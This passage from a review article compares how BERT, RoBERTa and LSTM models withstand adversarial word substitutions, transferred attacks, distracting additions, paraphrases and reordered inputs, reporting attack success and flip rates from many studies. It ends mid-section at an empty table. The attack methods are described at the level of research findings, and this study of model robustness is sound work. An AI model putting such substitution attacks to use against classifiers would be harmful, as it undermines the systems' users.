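| Before the attack | 86.0 | 94.2 | 89.4 |
| Words picked at random | 68.3 | 80.8 | 59.2 |
| Words ranked by importance | 11.5 | 12.5 | 4.0 |

On MR, the random version caused errors on about 21% of the sentences BERT had classified correctly, compared with 87% for the full attack. Truly random substitution would probably have caused fewer errors, because this version chose only the positions at random and still queried BERT to find the most damaging replacement for each word. The experiment did not include an LSTM.

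Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, made the replacements random too, and compared BERT with a BiLSTM. They finished the work in January 2021 but published it a year later. For each input, they considered every version that replaces up to a quarter of the words, with at most five candidates per word from HowNet. Their robustness score is

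PR = altered versions classified correctly / all altered versions

There are far too many versions to test them all, so they drew 5,000 at random for each input. The estimate is within 0.025 of the true score with a probability of at least 99.5%, by a standard bound on sampling error.

Their own attack found a harmful version of 89.9% of the IMDB reviews that BERT had classified correctly. Yet 90.66% of reviews had a PR above 0.9, meaning that BERT was right on more than nine in ten random versions. The two figures are compatible because each review has so many versions. If 53 words in a review each have five replacements, there are about 10³⁷ ways to replace them all. Even if only one version in a billion caused an error, there would be about 10²⁸ harmful versions.

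On MR, 90.97% of inputs had a PR above 0.9 for BERT, compared with 79.22% for the BiLSTM. PR counts correct answers rather than unchanged answers, so BERT's higher ordinary accuracy could explain part of this gap. But 90.97% is above BERT's ordinary accuracy of 89.60%, which suggests that the sample left out inputs the models already got wrong.

Yang and colleagues reported that BERT also had better PR scores on IMDB and SNLI. Their other two measures agree on IMDB but not on SNLI. These are the success rate of their attack and the result of testing every possible single replacement in a sample of 200 inputs.

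| BiLSTM / BERT | Attack success rate | Inputs that withstood every single replacement |
|---|---|---|
| MR | 74.4 / 65.0 | 64.0 / 80.0 |
| IMDB | 98.9 / 89.9 | 84.4 / 87.3 |
| SNLI | 76.4 / 84.5 | 43.1 / 28.6 |

On SNLI, BERT was more reliable under random word replacement but easier to defeat with replacements found by search. Some of those defeats may not be real errors, because replacing a noun in a short hypothesis can change the correct answer.

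The 0.9 threshold is fairly lenient, since an input passes even if 9% of its random versions cause errors. But the random versions are much more heavily edited than most ordinary rewordings. There are far more ways to change many words than a few, so a random draw usually replaces close to a quarter of the text.

Yang and colleagues concluded that the errors found by attacks are ordinary generalization errors, which users would also encounter occasionally. They assume that people choose among synonyms at random. But people mostly choose common words that suit the sentence, while Mozes and colleagues found that attacks favor rare ones. Drawing synonyms at random from a dictionary therefore probably overstates how often users would encounter these errors.

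Random replacement can change the meaning too. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021) checked synonym replacements by hand and removed those that changed the meaning. Each check took about a minute on average, so checking 5,000 versions of each of 1,000 inputs would take more than nine years of nonstop work.

Older models can also tolerate many random edits. Wang and colleagues replaced 10% of the words in AG news items with arbitrary dictionary words, and a convolutional network's accuracy fell by only 2.4%. A news item usually contains plenty of other words that reveal its topic. *On Sensitivity of Deep Learning Based Text Classification Algorithms* (2022) tested a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT by adding or removing punctuation and very common words. All three were robust to a few changes, but many changes lowered accuracy significantly,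 even for BERT.

### Examples made for another model

A transfer test evaluates a model on texts that an attacker altered to fool a different model. The attacker chose the edits without using the model being tested.

Jin and colleagues tested transfer with TextFooler, and Wang and colleagues tested it with PWWS and two other attacks. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) used swarm search with HowNet replacements. The largest study, *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2020), covered 63 models. Its BERT figures are averages over BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

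| Source, dataset and attack | Accuracy of BERT on examples made for an LSTM | Accuracy of an LSTM on examples made for BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, IMDB, TextFooler | 87.9 | 85.1 |
| Jin and colleagues, SNLI, TextFooler (ESIM as the LSTM) | 59.3 | 54.6 |
| Wang and colleagues, AG, PWWS | 93.0 | 82.5 |
| Yuan and colleagues, AG, PWWS | 81.0 | 64.3 |
| *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, IMDB, swarm | 80.7 | 82.9 |
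| *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, SST-2, swarm | 69.5 | 63.4 |
| *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, SNLI, swarm | 61.4 | 51.6 |

BERT did better in six of the seven rows. When TextFooler attacked each model directly on IMDB, accuracy fell to 13.6% for BERT and 0.3% for the LSTM. However, each model correctly classified most of the texts made to fool the other, so many of the harmful wordings were specific to one model.

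The two AG rows differ partly because Yuan and colleagues used only texts that had fooled the original target, while Wang and colleagues also included texts on which the attack had failed.

The two columns in each row use different texts, which complicates the comparison. TextFooler changed more words when it attacked BERT, so the LSTM was tested on the more heavily edited reviews. Examples made for a convolutional network avoid this problem, since both models can be tested on the same texts. On such examples from IMDB, Jin and colleagues measured 84.9% accuracy for the LSTM and 90.2% for BERT, a gap of 5.3 points, compared with 1.1 on unaltered reviews. On AG, Wang and colleagues reported 70.5% for the LSTM and 90.5% for BERT, using PWWS examples made for a convolutional network.

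Even this comparison may favor BERT. The convolutional network and the LSTM in Jin and colleagues' experiment used the same GloVe vectors, so they probably share weaknesses that BERT lacks. Yuan and colleagues found that how a model splits up text affected transfer more than its architecture, word vectors or depth did. Examples made for models that read whole words fooled models with GloVe vectors 39% to 50% of the time, character-level models about 22% of the time and the BERT family about 17%. The rate was about 32% to 34% for models with ELMo features, which come from large-scale pretraining.

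Pretraining may not fully explain BERT's advantage. BERT also splits unfamiliar words into smaller pieces, and the character models resisted most transferred attacks because they don't depend on whole words. Yuan and colleagues suggested that both pretraining and word pieces helped BERT. They also observed that BERT models tend to spread their attention over more words than the other models do, which would make a few replacements less damaging.

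Jin et al. and Li et al. both found that attacks transfer more readily on inference than on classification. One likely reason is that some of the altered hypotheses no longer have the original answer, so any good model would "fail" on them, whichever model the attacker had used.

### Replacement rules

In *Model Robustness with Text Classification*, Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2020) attacked a convolutional network trained on Amazon electronics reviews and turned the replacements that changed its answers into general rules. The rules included replacing "good" with "fantastic" and "small" with "tiny" before a noun. The researchers then applied the rules to an LSTM and to DistilBERT, the compressed version of BERT.

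| Words changed | LSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.1 | 93.0 |
| 1 | 86.1 | 92.0 |
| 2 | 85.2 | 90.4 |
| 3 | 84.9 | 88.4 |

One change lowered the LSTM's accuracy by three points and DistilBERT's by one. After three changes, DistilBERT had lost slightly more than the LSTM, but it was still 3.5 points more accurate. Singh and colleagues attributed DistilBERT's smaller loss after one change to the way a Transformer builds each word's representation from the surrounding words, but they did not test this.

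Accuracy may also understate how many answers changed, because "fantastic" can change a wrong answer on a positive review to a right one. At least one rule changes the meaning by replacing "first" with "second".

Yuan and colleagues built a much more damaging set of rules from the combined predictions of six models. For comparison, they derived a second set from the training data alone, without using a neural network. For each word w and label z, they calculated

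PMI(w, z) = p(w, z) / (p(w) p(z))

This measures how much more often the word and label occur together than they would by chance. A replacement ranks highly if the original word is associated with the correct label and the new word with a wrong one. Attacks with either set of rules could change up to 30% of the words and made no queries to the tested model.

| Success rate, LSTM / BERT | AG News | MR |
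|---|---|---|
| Rules from word counts | 45.1 / 19.7 | 87.3 / 45.1 |
| Rules from six models | 75.9 / 33.0 | 95.3 / 58.3 |
| PWWS aimed at each model | 64.1 / 33.2 | 95.2 / 78.5 |

On MR, edits chosen from word counts alone succeeded against the LSTM on 87.3% of sentences, so it must have relied heavily on associations between single words and labels. BERT relied on them too, but much less. Some of the rules substitute poor synonyms, such as "brainy" for "brilliant", and others arguably change the reviewer's verdict, such as "mediocre" for "average".

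BERT has a large advantage under these rules, but the rules don't represent ordinary rewording. They are designed to use words that the training data links to the wrong label, and many models are vulnerable to such words. The difference was only four percentage points on SNLI, where similar rules succeeded on 72.4% of inputs against the LSTM-based ESIM and 68.4% against XLNet, a pretrained Transformer from 2019.

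### Fixed additions

An edit can also be the same for every input. Aspillaga and colleagues used such edits on MNLI to compare large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet with two older models, a plain BiLSTM and a stacked BiLSTM that had won a 2017 competition. One test added "and true is true" to the hypothesis, another added it five times to the premise, and a third added "and false is not true" to the hypothesis. None of these additions affects whether the premise implies the hypothesis.

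The table gives accuracy on test text of the same types as the training text. The percentages in brackets are relative losses, so a fall from 90.0 to 64.3 is listed as 28.5% rather than 25.7 percentage points.

| | Unaltered | Premise lengthened | "and true is true" | "and false is not true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 90.0 | 87.5 (2.8%) | 64.3 (28.5%) | 59.0 (34.4%) |
| BERT | 86.0 | 83.7 (2.7%) | 61.2 (28.8%) | 57.3 (33.4%) |
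| Stacked BiLSTM | 74.2 | 48.2 (35.0%) | 47.2 (36.4%) | 39.5 (46.8%) |
| Plain BiLSTM | 70.2 | 49.7 (29.2%) | 57.0 (18.8%) | 51.4 (26.8%) |

BERT and RoBERTa were far more robust when the premise was longer. They can compare each word of the hypothesis directly with the premise, which may help them ignore the repeated phrase. Their robustness here could therefore come from the architecture rather than from pretraining.

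When the hypothesis contained "and true is true", RoBERTa was still more accurate than the plain BiLSTM, but its lead fell from 19.8 points to 7.3. It also lost a larger share of its accuracy, so which model was more robust depends on the measure.

For someone choosing a model, accuracy after the edit is the most useful figure, and RoBERTa's is the highest. But that figure reflects general ability as well as robustness, since a model that starts 20 points ahead can lose a lot and still score highest. Relative loss is a better measure of how much the edit disturbs the model, but a model that guesses can't lose much. Always choosing the most common label scores 35.4% on this dataset, so the plain BiLSTM had only 34.8 points to lose, while RoBERTa had 54.6. RoBERTa kept 53% of its advantage over that baseline and the plain BiLSTM kept 62%. The plain BiLSTM therefore still looks steadier than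 RoBERTa after this correction, although the stacked one does not.

A flip rate would have measured robustness more directly, because a weaker model has more wrong answers that an edit can turn into right ones.

The errors don't seem to be caused simply by added length. Aspillaga and colleagues added the phrase to the hypothesis between one and five times and tested XLNet on each version. The first addition lowered its accuracy by about 20%, but further repetitions restored it almost to its original level. The models also made different errors, with BERT mostly labelling implied hypotheses as neutral and RoBERTa mostly labelling neutral ones as implied.

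These additions preserve the correct answer but are not paraphrases. "He ran like an athlete and true is true" is true in the same circumstances as "He ran like an athlete", but nobody would write it as a rewording. The test measures distraction by irrelevant words, so it gives little reason to think that RoBERTa would handle an ordinary rewording worse than a BiLSTM would.

Another of their tests shows why consistent answers alone can be misleading evidence of robustness. They replaced a word in a sentence with its antonym, which should make the new sentence contradict the original. The plain BiLSTM classified 13.2% of these pairs correctly and the stacked one 15.1%, while BERT and RoBERTa both scored about 64%. A model that does not distinguish "failure" from "success" will probably also keep its answer when a synonym replaces either word, but only because it is insensitive to the words.

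In question answering, the pretrained models scored higher than an LSTM-based system and lost less accuracy when the passages were edited. Aspillaga and colleagues used SQuAD passages to which earlier researchers had added strings of words chosen to mislead other systems, and reported each model's worst result on them. Exact-match accuracy fell from 85.8% to 77.3% for RoBERTa, from 82.5% to 71.4% for BERT and from 60.8% to 35.7% for the LSTM-based system. Here too, the edits added distracting text rather than paraphrasing the original.

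### CheckList

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a testing method that comes closer to ordinary rewording. Its invariance tests make a small change to the input that should not affect the answer. The failure rate is the share of cases in which the model's prediction changes and the predicted probability moves by more than 0.1, so it is nearly a flip rate.

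For sentiment, Ribeiro and colleagues took BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on SST-2 film reviews and tested them on tweets to airlines. In one test, they replaced neutral words, for example changing "the nightmare continues" to "our nightmare continues". The other task was to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing.

| Failure rate (%) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
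| Sentiment, neutral word replaced | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Sentiment, place name replaced | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Question pairs, word replaced by a synonym | 13.1 | 12.7 |
| Question pairs, two adjacent letters swapped | 18.2 | 12.0 |

A failure rate of about 13% for synonyms is much lower than TextFooler's success rate of 80% or more against BERT on classification, but it is still high for changes as small as "organized" to "organised". RoBERTa's extra pretraining made almost no difference on the first and third tests.

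The tests that used question pairs built from scratch were harder. Ribeiro and colleagues filled simple templates with synonyms to make duplicate questions, such as "How can I become more vocal?" and "How can I become more outspoken?" BERT failed to recognise 22.8% of these pairs as duplicates, and RoBERTa 39.2%. When the researchers paired a real question with a light rewording of itself, such as one beginning "Do you think", BERT missed 69.0% of the matches and RoBERTa 25.0%. The two models had almost the same accuracy on the ordinary test set, 91.1% for BERT and 91.3% for RoBERTa.

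Tan and colleagues warned that CheckList may overestimate reliability, because people write most of its examples by hand and can't guess which inputs will make a large model fail. The objection is fair if the aim is to find the worst case. But the published sentiment figures may underestimate typical reliability, because Ribeiro and colleagues chose to present tests with high failure rates. The sentiment models also faced unfamiliar text, since tweets to airlines differ greatly from film reviews, and not only altered wording.

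CheckList has no LSTM baseline. The other sentiment systems that Ribeiro and colleagues tested were commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which changed their answers on 9.4%, 16.2% and 12.4% of the tweets, respectively, when a neutral word changed. The comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining, because the systems differed in training data and possibly in architecture.

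## Whole-sentence paraphrases

Most of the edits covered so far replace or add words and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. People often change a sentence's structure too when they reword it, for instance by moving a clause to the front. In 2018, before Google released BERT, two research groups built programs that rewrite whole sentences and used them to test the models of the time.

*Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) introduced a network that rewrites a sentence in a requested grammatical form. The training examples came from a collection of more than 50 million sentence pairs, each pairing an English sentence with a machine translation of its Czech version back into English. A parser identified the grammatical structure of both sentences, so the network could learn to turn one form into the other.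 Given "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" and a request for a prepositional phrase at the start, the network returned "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure".

That was enough to make a BiLSTM with GloVe vectors misjudge the sentiment. Iyyer and colleagues rewrote each held-out sentence using ten grammatical templates, and counted it as broken if the BiLSTM classified the original correctly but at least one rewrite incorrectly. The rewrites broke 41.8% of sentences from SST film reviews and 33.8% of pairs from SICK, a small inference dataset. Translation into Czech and back, also with ten versions per sentence, broke about 20% of each dataset.

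A sentence counts as broken if even one of its ten rewrites fails, so the 41.8% is not a flip rate. If the rewrites failed independently, a failure rate of 5.3% per rewrite would produce the same figure. Some of the failures were not real errors. When crowdworkers labelled 100 of the harmful SST rewrites, their labels matched the originals 77.1% of the time. Adding similar rewrites to the BiLSTM's training data lowered the share of broken sentences to 31.4% on SST and 19.8% on SICK, with almost no change in ordinary accuracy. Part of the weakness therefore came from labelled data with too little variety in sentence structure.

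Two years before CheckList, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, looked for small rewordings that cause errors across many inputs. They translated sentences into Portuguese and French and back, picked out the versions that changed a model's answer, and generalised these into replacement rules. To decide whether a rewrite x′ kept the meaning of a sentence x, they used the probabilities from the translation models:

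S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x))

When a sentence has many good paraphrases, the probability is spread over all of them, so each one looks unlikely on its own. To correct for this, each paraphrase's probability was divided by P(x|x), the probability of getting the original sentence back.

On BiDAF, the LSTM-based question answering system, changing "What is" to "What's" turned 2% of the correct answers into wrong ones, and adding a second question mark did the same for 3%. On a simple sentiment classifier that uses single words and word pairs, changing "movie" to "film" made 2% of the correct answers wrong. These rates are low, given that the researchers chose each rule for the errors it caused in that model. A separate search on each review found a rewrite that kept the meaning and caused an error in 26% of trials. People who had ten attempts per review found one in 25%.

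### The same paraphrases for old and new models

In June 2023, Verma and colleagues gave a BiLSTM, BERT and RoBERTa the same whole-sentence paraphrases. No other experiment tests the question so directly. They started with 2,400 sentence pairs from three textual entailment competitions of the mid-2000s, which have only two labels: the premise implies the hypothesis, or it doesn't. They built the test set in four steps:

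1. A T5 model fine-tuned on PAWS, a dataset of paraphrase pairs, rewrote each premise and each hypothesis three times, giving 14,400 new sentences.
2. The researchers discarded rewrites that shared too many words with the original, which left 2,449.
3. Crowdworkers rated how well each rewrite kept the meaning, from 0 to 100, and marked ungrammatical ones. The 1,350 grammatical rewrites that scored above 75 stayed in.
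4. The researchers matched these with the original pairs and removed 52 cases in which the rewording had changed the correct label.

The result was 1,126 pairs, of which 402 have a new premise, 602 a new hypothesis and 122 both. The crowdworkers' ratings eliminated 45% of the rewrites they assessed, so without this step the test would have included many bad paraphrases.

Even the surviving rewrites are not always exact. In the example about the G8 summit, the cost "is expected to top $150 million" in the original premise but "will top" that amount in the rewrite. The researchers checked in the last step that the label was the same for both, but the rewrite is more certain than the original.

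The competitions' own training sets were too small, so Verma and colleagues trained the models on MNLI, using the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa. The BiLSTM used GloVe vectors and had 64 hidden units, and the bag-of-words model averaged the GloVe vectors of the words in each sentence. They did not train GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, on the task, but prompted it for a yes-or-no answer.

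| Model | Flip rate | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, reworded pairs | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 15.27 | 53.99 | 54.70 | 67.97 |
| BiLSTM | 16.69 | 51.59 | 51.24 | 66.68 |
| BERT | 9.50 | 72.11 | 72.55 | 90.04 |
| RoBERTa | 7.99 | 83.83 | 82.59 | 92.68 |
| GPT-3 | 10.12 | 80.90 | 79.12 | — |

BERT's answer changed on 107 of the 1,126 pairs and the BiLSTM's on 188, but each model's accuracy changed by less than half a point.

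Rewording both sentences instead of one raised the flip rate by 6.0 percentage points for the BiLSTM, 5.0 for BERT and 4.8 for RoBERTa. With only 122 such pairs, these increases are too similar to suggest that any model was more robust to the heavier rewording.

All these rates are far below the success rates of synonym attacks. Nobody had searched for paraphrases that would fool the tested models, and people had checked their meaning. On this evidence, BERT and RoBERTa were fairly robust to ordinary paraphrase, and changed their predictions about half as often as the BiLSTM.

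### How much of the difference is accuracy?

Verma and colleagues warned that the older models' higher flip rates might be related to their accuracy, which was barely above chance. They also found that RoBERTa flipped on 5.5% of the pairs it had originally classified correctly and 20.88% of those it had classified incorrectly. A less accurate model has more wrong answers, so it would flip more often overall even if its flip rates for right and wrong answers were the same as RoBERTa's.

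Their figures allow a rough test of this explanation, which they did not carry out themselves. Take RoBERTa's two rates and apply them to another model's accuracy A:

predicted flip rate = A × 5.5% + (1 − A) × 20.88%

For BERT, with A = 0.7211, this gives 9.8%, and the actual rate was 9.5%. Accuracy can therefore explain the whole difference between BERT and RoBERTa. For the BiLSTM it gives 12.9%, but the actual rate was 16.7%, so the BiLSTM was less steady than its accuracy implies. By this calculation, accuracy explains a little under half of the gap between the BiLSTM and BERT.

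Each model's flip rates can also be calculated separately for right and wrong answers. With two labels, every flip turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. BERT made 107 flips and had a net gain of five right answers, so 56 flips went from wrong to right and 51 from right to wrong. The same arithmetic gives the last two columns below and reproduces the two rates that Verma and colleagues published for RoBERTa.

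| Model | Actual flip rate | Predicted from RoBERTa's rates | Flips among right answers | Flips among wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 15.3 | 12.6 | 13.5 | 17.4 |
| BiLSTM | 16.7 | 12.9 | 16.5 | 16.9 |
| BERT | 9.5 | 9.8 | 6.3 | 17.8 |
| RoBERTa | 8.0 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 20.9 |
| GPT-3 | 10.1 | 8.4 | 7.4 | 21.9 |

All five models changed their answers at similar rates on pairs they had originally got wrong. The pretrained models were more stable than the others only on pairs they had originally got right. The BiLSTM's correct answers were no more stable than its wrong ones, as one would expect if most of its correct answers were lucky guesses.

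This points to a flaw in the prediction of 12.9%, which assumes that the BiLSTM's right answers flip as rarely as RoBERTa's. There was probably a sound basis for most of RoBERTa's right answers, but not for most of the BiLSTM's. Suppose instead that each model has a sound basis for some answers and guesses the rest, and that half of the guesses are right. RoBERTa's 182 wrong answers then imply 182 right guesses. If right guesses flip as often as wrong ones, RoBERTa's other answers flipped only 1.8% of the time. Applying these two rates to the other models predicts 12.5% for BERT and 20.3% for the BiLSTM.

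The BiLSTM's actual rate of 16.7% lies between the two predictions, so accuracy explains either about half of its disadvantage or all of it, depending on the assumption. Neither assumption is quite realistic, because wrong answers often come from a consistent mistake rather than a guess. The inputs to both calculations are also noisy. RoBERTa's rate for wrong answers is based on 38 flips and has a standard error of about three points. The items RoBERTa gets wrong are also probably harder than many of those the BiLSTM gets wrong.

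A bigger problem is that the BiLSTM could not do the task. Its accuracy of 51.6% is within about one standard error of 50%, and accuracy that close to chance is almost no guide to the flip rate. A model that guessed at random would flip half the time and one that always answered "no" would never flip, but both would score about 50% on a balanced test.

The BiLSTM may hardly have learned its training task either. It scored 66.7% on MNLI, where Verma and colleagues probably counted only two labels too, since their BERT's 90.0% is higher than the 86.0% that Aspillaga and colleagues measured for a large BERT with the usual three. Roughly a third of MNLI pairs are implications, so always answering "not implied" would score about two thirds. Aspillaga and colleagues' plain BiLSTM reached 70.2% on the harder three-label task, so stronger LSTMs were available.

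The experiment is good evidence that BERT and RoBERTa kept their answers on more than 90% of ordinary paraphrases, but much weaker evidence that pretraining made them more consistent than an LSTM that had properly learned the same task.

### Reworded questions

Question answering allows a comparison with LSTMs that could do the task. In *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, Gan and Ng (2019) tested BERT and two LSTM-based systems, BiDAF and DrQA, on reworded questions from SQuAD. A paraphrasing network rewrote the questions, guided by suggestions from a database of equivalent phrases. Gan and Ng kept a rewrite only if two people agreed that it had the same meaning as the original. This produced 1,062 reworded questions, such as "What was going on with subscriber numbers" for "What was happening to subscriber numbers". They also wrote 56 harder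 ones by hand, using words that appear in the passage near a wrong answer.

| F1, original → reworded | 1,062 ordinary rewordings | 56 misleading rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.8 → 87.6 | 89.3 → 63.2 |
| DrQA | 76.3 → 74.3 | 81.0 → 48.9 |
| BiDAF | 76.9 → 73.5 | 81.6 → 38.3 |

BERT was no more robust to the ordinary rewordings than DrQA or BiDAF. Its score fell 3.2 points, compared with 2.0 for DrQA and 3.3 for BiDAF, though it remained far more accurate than either. BERT lost the least on the misleading rewordings, but that set is tiny. Its exact matches fell from 46 to 32, DrQA's from 40 to 22 and BiDAF's from 42 to 17, so BERT lost only four fewer than DrQA.

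These losses are net of any wrong answers that the rewording corrected, so they probably make the LSTMs look more robust than they were. On the ordinary rewordings, BERT had 40 fewer exact matches and DrQA 22 fewer, but DrQA started with about twice as many wrong answers that the rewording could have corrected. If the rewording had corrected 5% of each system's wrong answers, BERT and DrQA would both have lost 5.5% of their right answers, and BiDAF 8.2%. Gan and Ng did not report flip rates, so the true figures are unknown. Still, their results show no sign of the large gap that Verma and colleagues found.

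Some of the fragility came from the labelled data. Gan and Ng added 25,000 machine-reworded questions to the training set and retrained all three systems. On the ordinary rewordings, this recovered about one point of F1 for BERT, 0.8 for DrQA and 2.4 for BiDAF. A second set of questions, which used words from the passage, raised BERT's score on the misleading rewordings from 63.2 to 73.9. Pretraining had evidently not taught BERT everything it could learn from reworded questions. *Improving Lexical Embeddings for Robust Question Answering* (2022) reported that a different method gained 1.0 point over BERT on the ordinary set and 4.2 on the misleading one.

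### Reworded facts

Fine-tuning complicates all of these tests, since a model may learn to be fragile from the labelled examples. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by testing models before any fine-tuning. They took facts from a database linked to Wikipedia, wrote each as a sentence with a blank, and tested whether a model would fill the blank with the same word when they reworded the sentence. For instance, a consistent model should complete "Seinfeld originally aired on" and "Seinfeld premiered on" with the same network.

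Experts put together 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as where a person was born or which company makes a product. Graduate students who judged a sample agreed with the experts on 95.5% of the paraphrases. Elazar and colleagues measured consistency on the 31 relations that allow only one correct answer. If a relation has n patterns, each fact produces n(n − 1)/2 pairs of wordings, and consistency is the share of these pairs for which the model gives the same answer to both wordings. Elazar and colleagues made the task easier by letting the models choose only among plausible answers, such as cities for a birthplace.

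| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Right with every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 45.8 | 58.5 | 27.0 |
| BERT Large | 48.1 | 61.1 | 29.5 |
| RoBERTa Base | 39.0 | 52.1 | 16.4 |
| RoBERTa Large | 43.2 | 56.3 | 22.5 |
| Always the commonest answer | 23.1 | 100.0 | 23.1 |

BERT Large gave different answers for 39% of the paraphrase pairs. It correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in" with Amsterdam, but completed "Adriaan Pauw is native to" with Madagascar and a third wording with Luxembourg.

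The 39% is not comparable with BERT's 9.5% in the entailment test, because the model had only two labels to choose from in that test and a long list of possible answers here. With two labels, two unrelated guesses would agree about half the time. The models also didn't know many of the facts. BERT Large's consistency was 65.2% on facts where at least one wording had produced the correct answer, and 48.1% on facts where none had. As in the entailment test, models were more consistent on items they could answer.

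RoBERTa was less consistent than BERT, although it was pretrained on about ten times as much text. Elazar and colleagues suggested that this was because Wikipedia made up most of BERT's text but only a small part of RoBERTa's, where other sources might have contradicted or crowded out Wikipedia's facts. If so, the result reflects the models' knowledge of Wikipedia rather than their sensitivity to wording. Elazar and colleagues also found that RoBERTa Large was slightly more consistent than BERT Large (69.7% against 67.5%) on pairs of patterns that differed only in grammatical structure, which supports this reading. RoBERTa also did better on the entailment test, which did not depend on recalling facts.

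They also tested versions of RoBERTa that other researchers had pretrained on smaller samples of Wikipedia and books.

| Pretraining text | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens (smaller network) | 11.2 | 37.1 |
| 10 million tokens | 17.3 | 29.8 |
| 100 million tokens | 22.1 | 31.5 |
| 1 billion tokens | 38.0 | 50.6 |

Increasing the pretraining data from 100 million to 1 billion tokens raised consistency by 19 points, some of the clearest evidence from the period that more pretraining makes answers more consistent. The smallest model doesn't fit this trend, possibly because it often gave the same answer regardless of the input. But greater factual knowledge could also explain the large gain, since accuracy rose by 16 points over the same step and models are more consistent about facts they know. The full RoBERTa Base, trained on far more text, reached only 52.1% consistency.

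Elazar and colleagues then tried to train BERT to be consistent by continuing its pretraining with an extra penalty whenever two wordings of the same fact led to different predicted probabilities. After training on three relations, consistency on 25 others rose from 58.2% to 64.0%, and accuracy rose by almost two points. But when they fine-tuned this BERT on SQuAD and tested it on the reworded questions from Gan and Ng, it did no better than an ordinary BERT, so this small gain in consistency did not carry over to the new task.

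### Changes of order and punctuation

Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Accurate, yet inconsistent?*, avoided the problem of imperfect paraphrases by keeping the wording of each sentence the same. They put a label such as "Premise:" or "Hypothesis:" before each sentence in an input and fine-tuned models on this format. At test time they either swapped the order of the two labelled sentences or replaced the colons with brackets, neither of which can affect the correct answer.

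| Answers that stayed the same (%) | MNLI, order swapped | MNLI, brackets | Quora question pairs, order swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa Large | 64.3 | 98.9 | 96.7 |
| Electra Large | 63.3 | 98.6 | 97.1 |
| GPT-2 Large | 56.8 | 96.9 | 94.1 |
| People | 96.0 | 96.0 | 98.3 |

The brackets had little effect on the models' answers, but on MNLI more than a third of the answers changed when the order changed. Jang and colleagues concluded that good accuracy does not guarantee that a model understands its input. They thought the models did better on question pairs because learning to recognise paraphrases teaches a model to attend to meaning.

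There is a simpler explanation for that last difference. If question A means the same as question B, then B means the same as A, so a model can ignore the labels and still be right after a swap. Implication works in only one direction, so a model that had learned to treat the first sentence as the premise, which was correct in every training example, would fail on the swapped pairs. It would be wrong about the input format but could still recognise that two sentences mean the same.

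Jang and colleagues found that training on two paraphrase tasks alongside inference helped. For RoBERTa Base, the share of MNLI answers that stayed the same after the swap rose from 60.3% to 65.4%, and the share on a much smaller entailment dataset rose from 66.4% to 86.5%. Training on all five of their tasks worked at least as well, reaching 66.7% and 89.0%. The benefit may therefore have come from extra and more varied training rather than from paraphrases in particular.

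This study and the one on reworded facts show that pretrained models were far from consistent. Neither included an LSTM, so they don't show whether the older models were worse.

### Current models

Models in 2026 answer far harder questions than these, but researchers still test whether their answers are consistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary tasks, some in text and some with images, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The tasks form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the tasks right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and across the variants in a family.

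Humanity's First Exam is not a paraphrase test. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the exam's variants may change the wording, the objects or the layout, so some are new tasks with different answers. Most of the difficulty also comes from the images, with 73% of the wrong answers involving visual perception.

Repetition alone would also produce much of the fall from 97% to 86%. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 88.5% of the time, even if wording has no effect. People also made mistakes on these tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* reports that four people attempted each of the 136 original tasks without help from software, and 90.8% of their answers were correct. The results don't show how often a current model changes its answer because of a paraphrase, though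 the rate is probably low for simple tasks in plain text.

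## Separating pretraining from architecture and model size

BERT's advantage over LSTMs could come from its pretraining, its much larger size, or self-attention, which a Transformer uses to relate each word to all the others. To separate these, researchers also need to test a Transformer without pretraining and an LSTM with it, which the usual comparison leaves out.

| | At most the word vectors pretrained | Network pretrained |
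|---|---|---|
| LSTM | the usual LSTM baseline | LSTM with ELMo features |
| Transformer | BERT's architecture, trained from scratch | BERT |

Models in the same row differ in pretraining, and models in the same column differ in architecture. None of the experiments below covers all four cells, and in most of them model size also varies.

### BERT without pretraining

In *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019) trained three sentiment classifiers on Yelp reviews: a BiLSTM with an attention layer, BERT, and a smaller, unpretrained model with BERT's architecture. On unaltered reviews, the BiLSTM was 90.7% accurate, BERT 93.7%, and the unpretrained model 87.3%. They then attacked the classifiers using 100 test reviews that all three had classified correctly.

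One attack went through each review from the first word, trying synonyms from a list. A greedy attack blanked out each word in turn to find the one that mattered most, then searched the vocabulary for a replacement that changed the answer. A constrained version picked the replacement that least changed the model's representation of the whole sentence. Another attack replaced the word the model gave the most attention.

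| Attack success rate (%) | LSTM | BERT design, no pretraining | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
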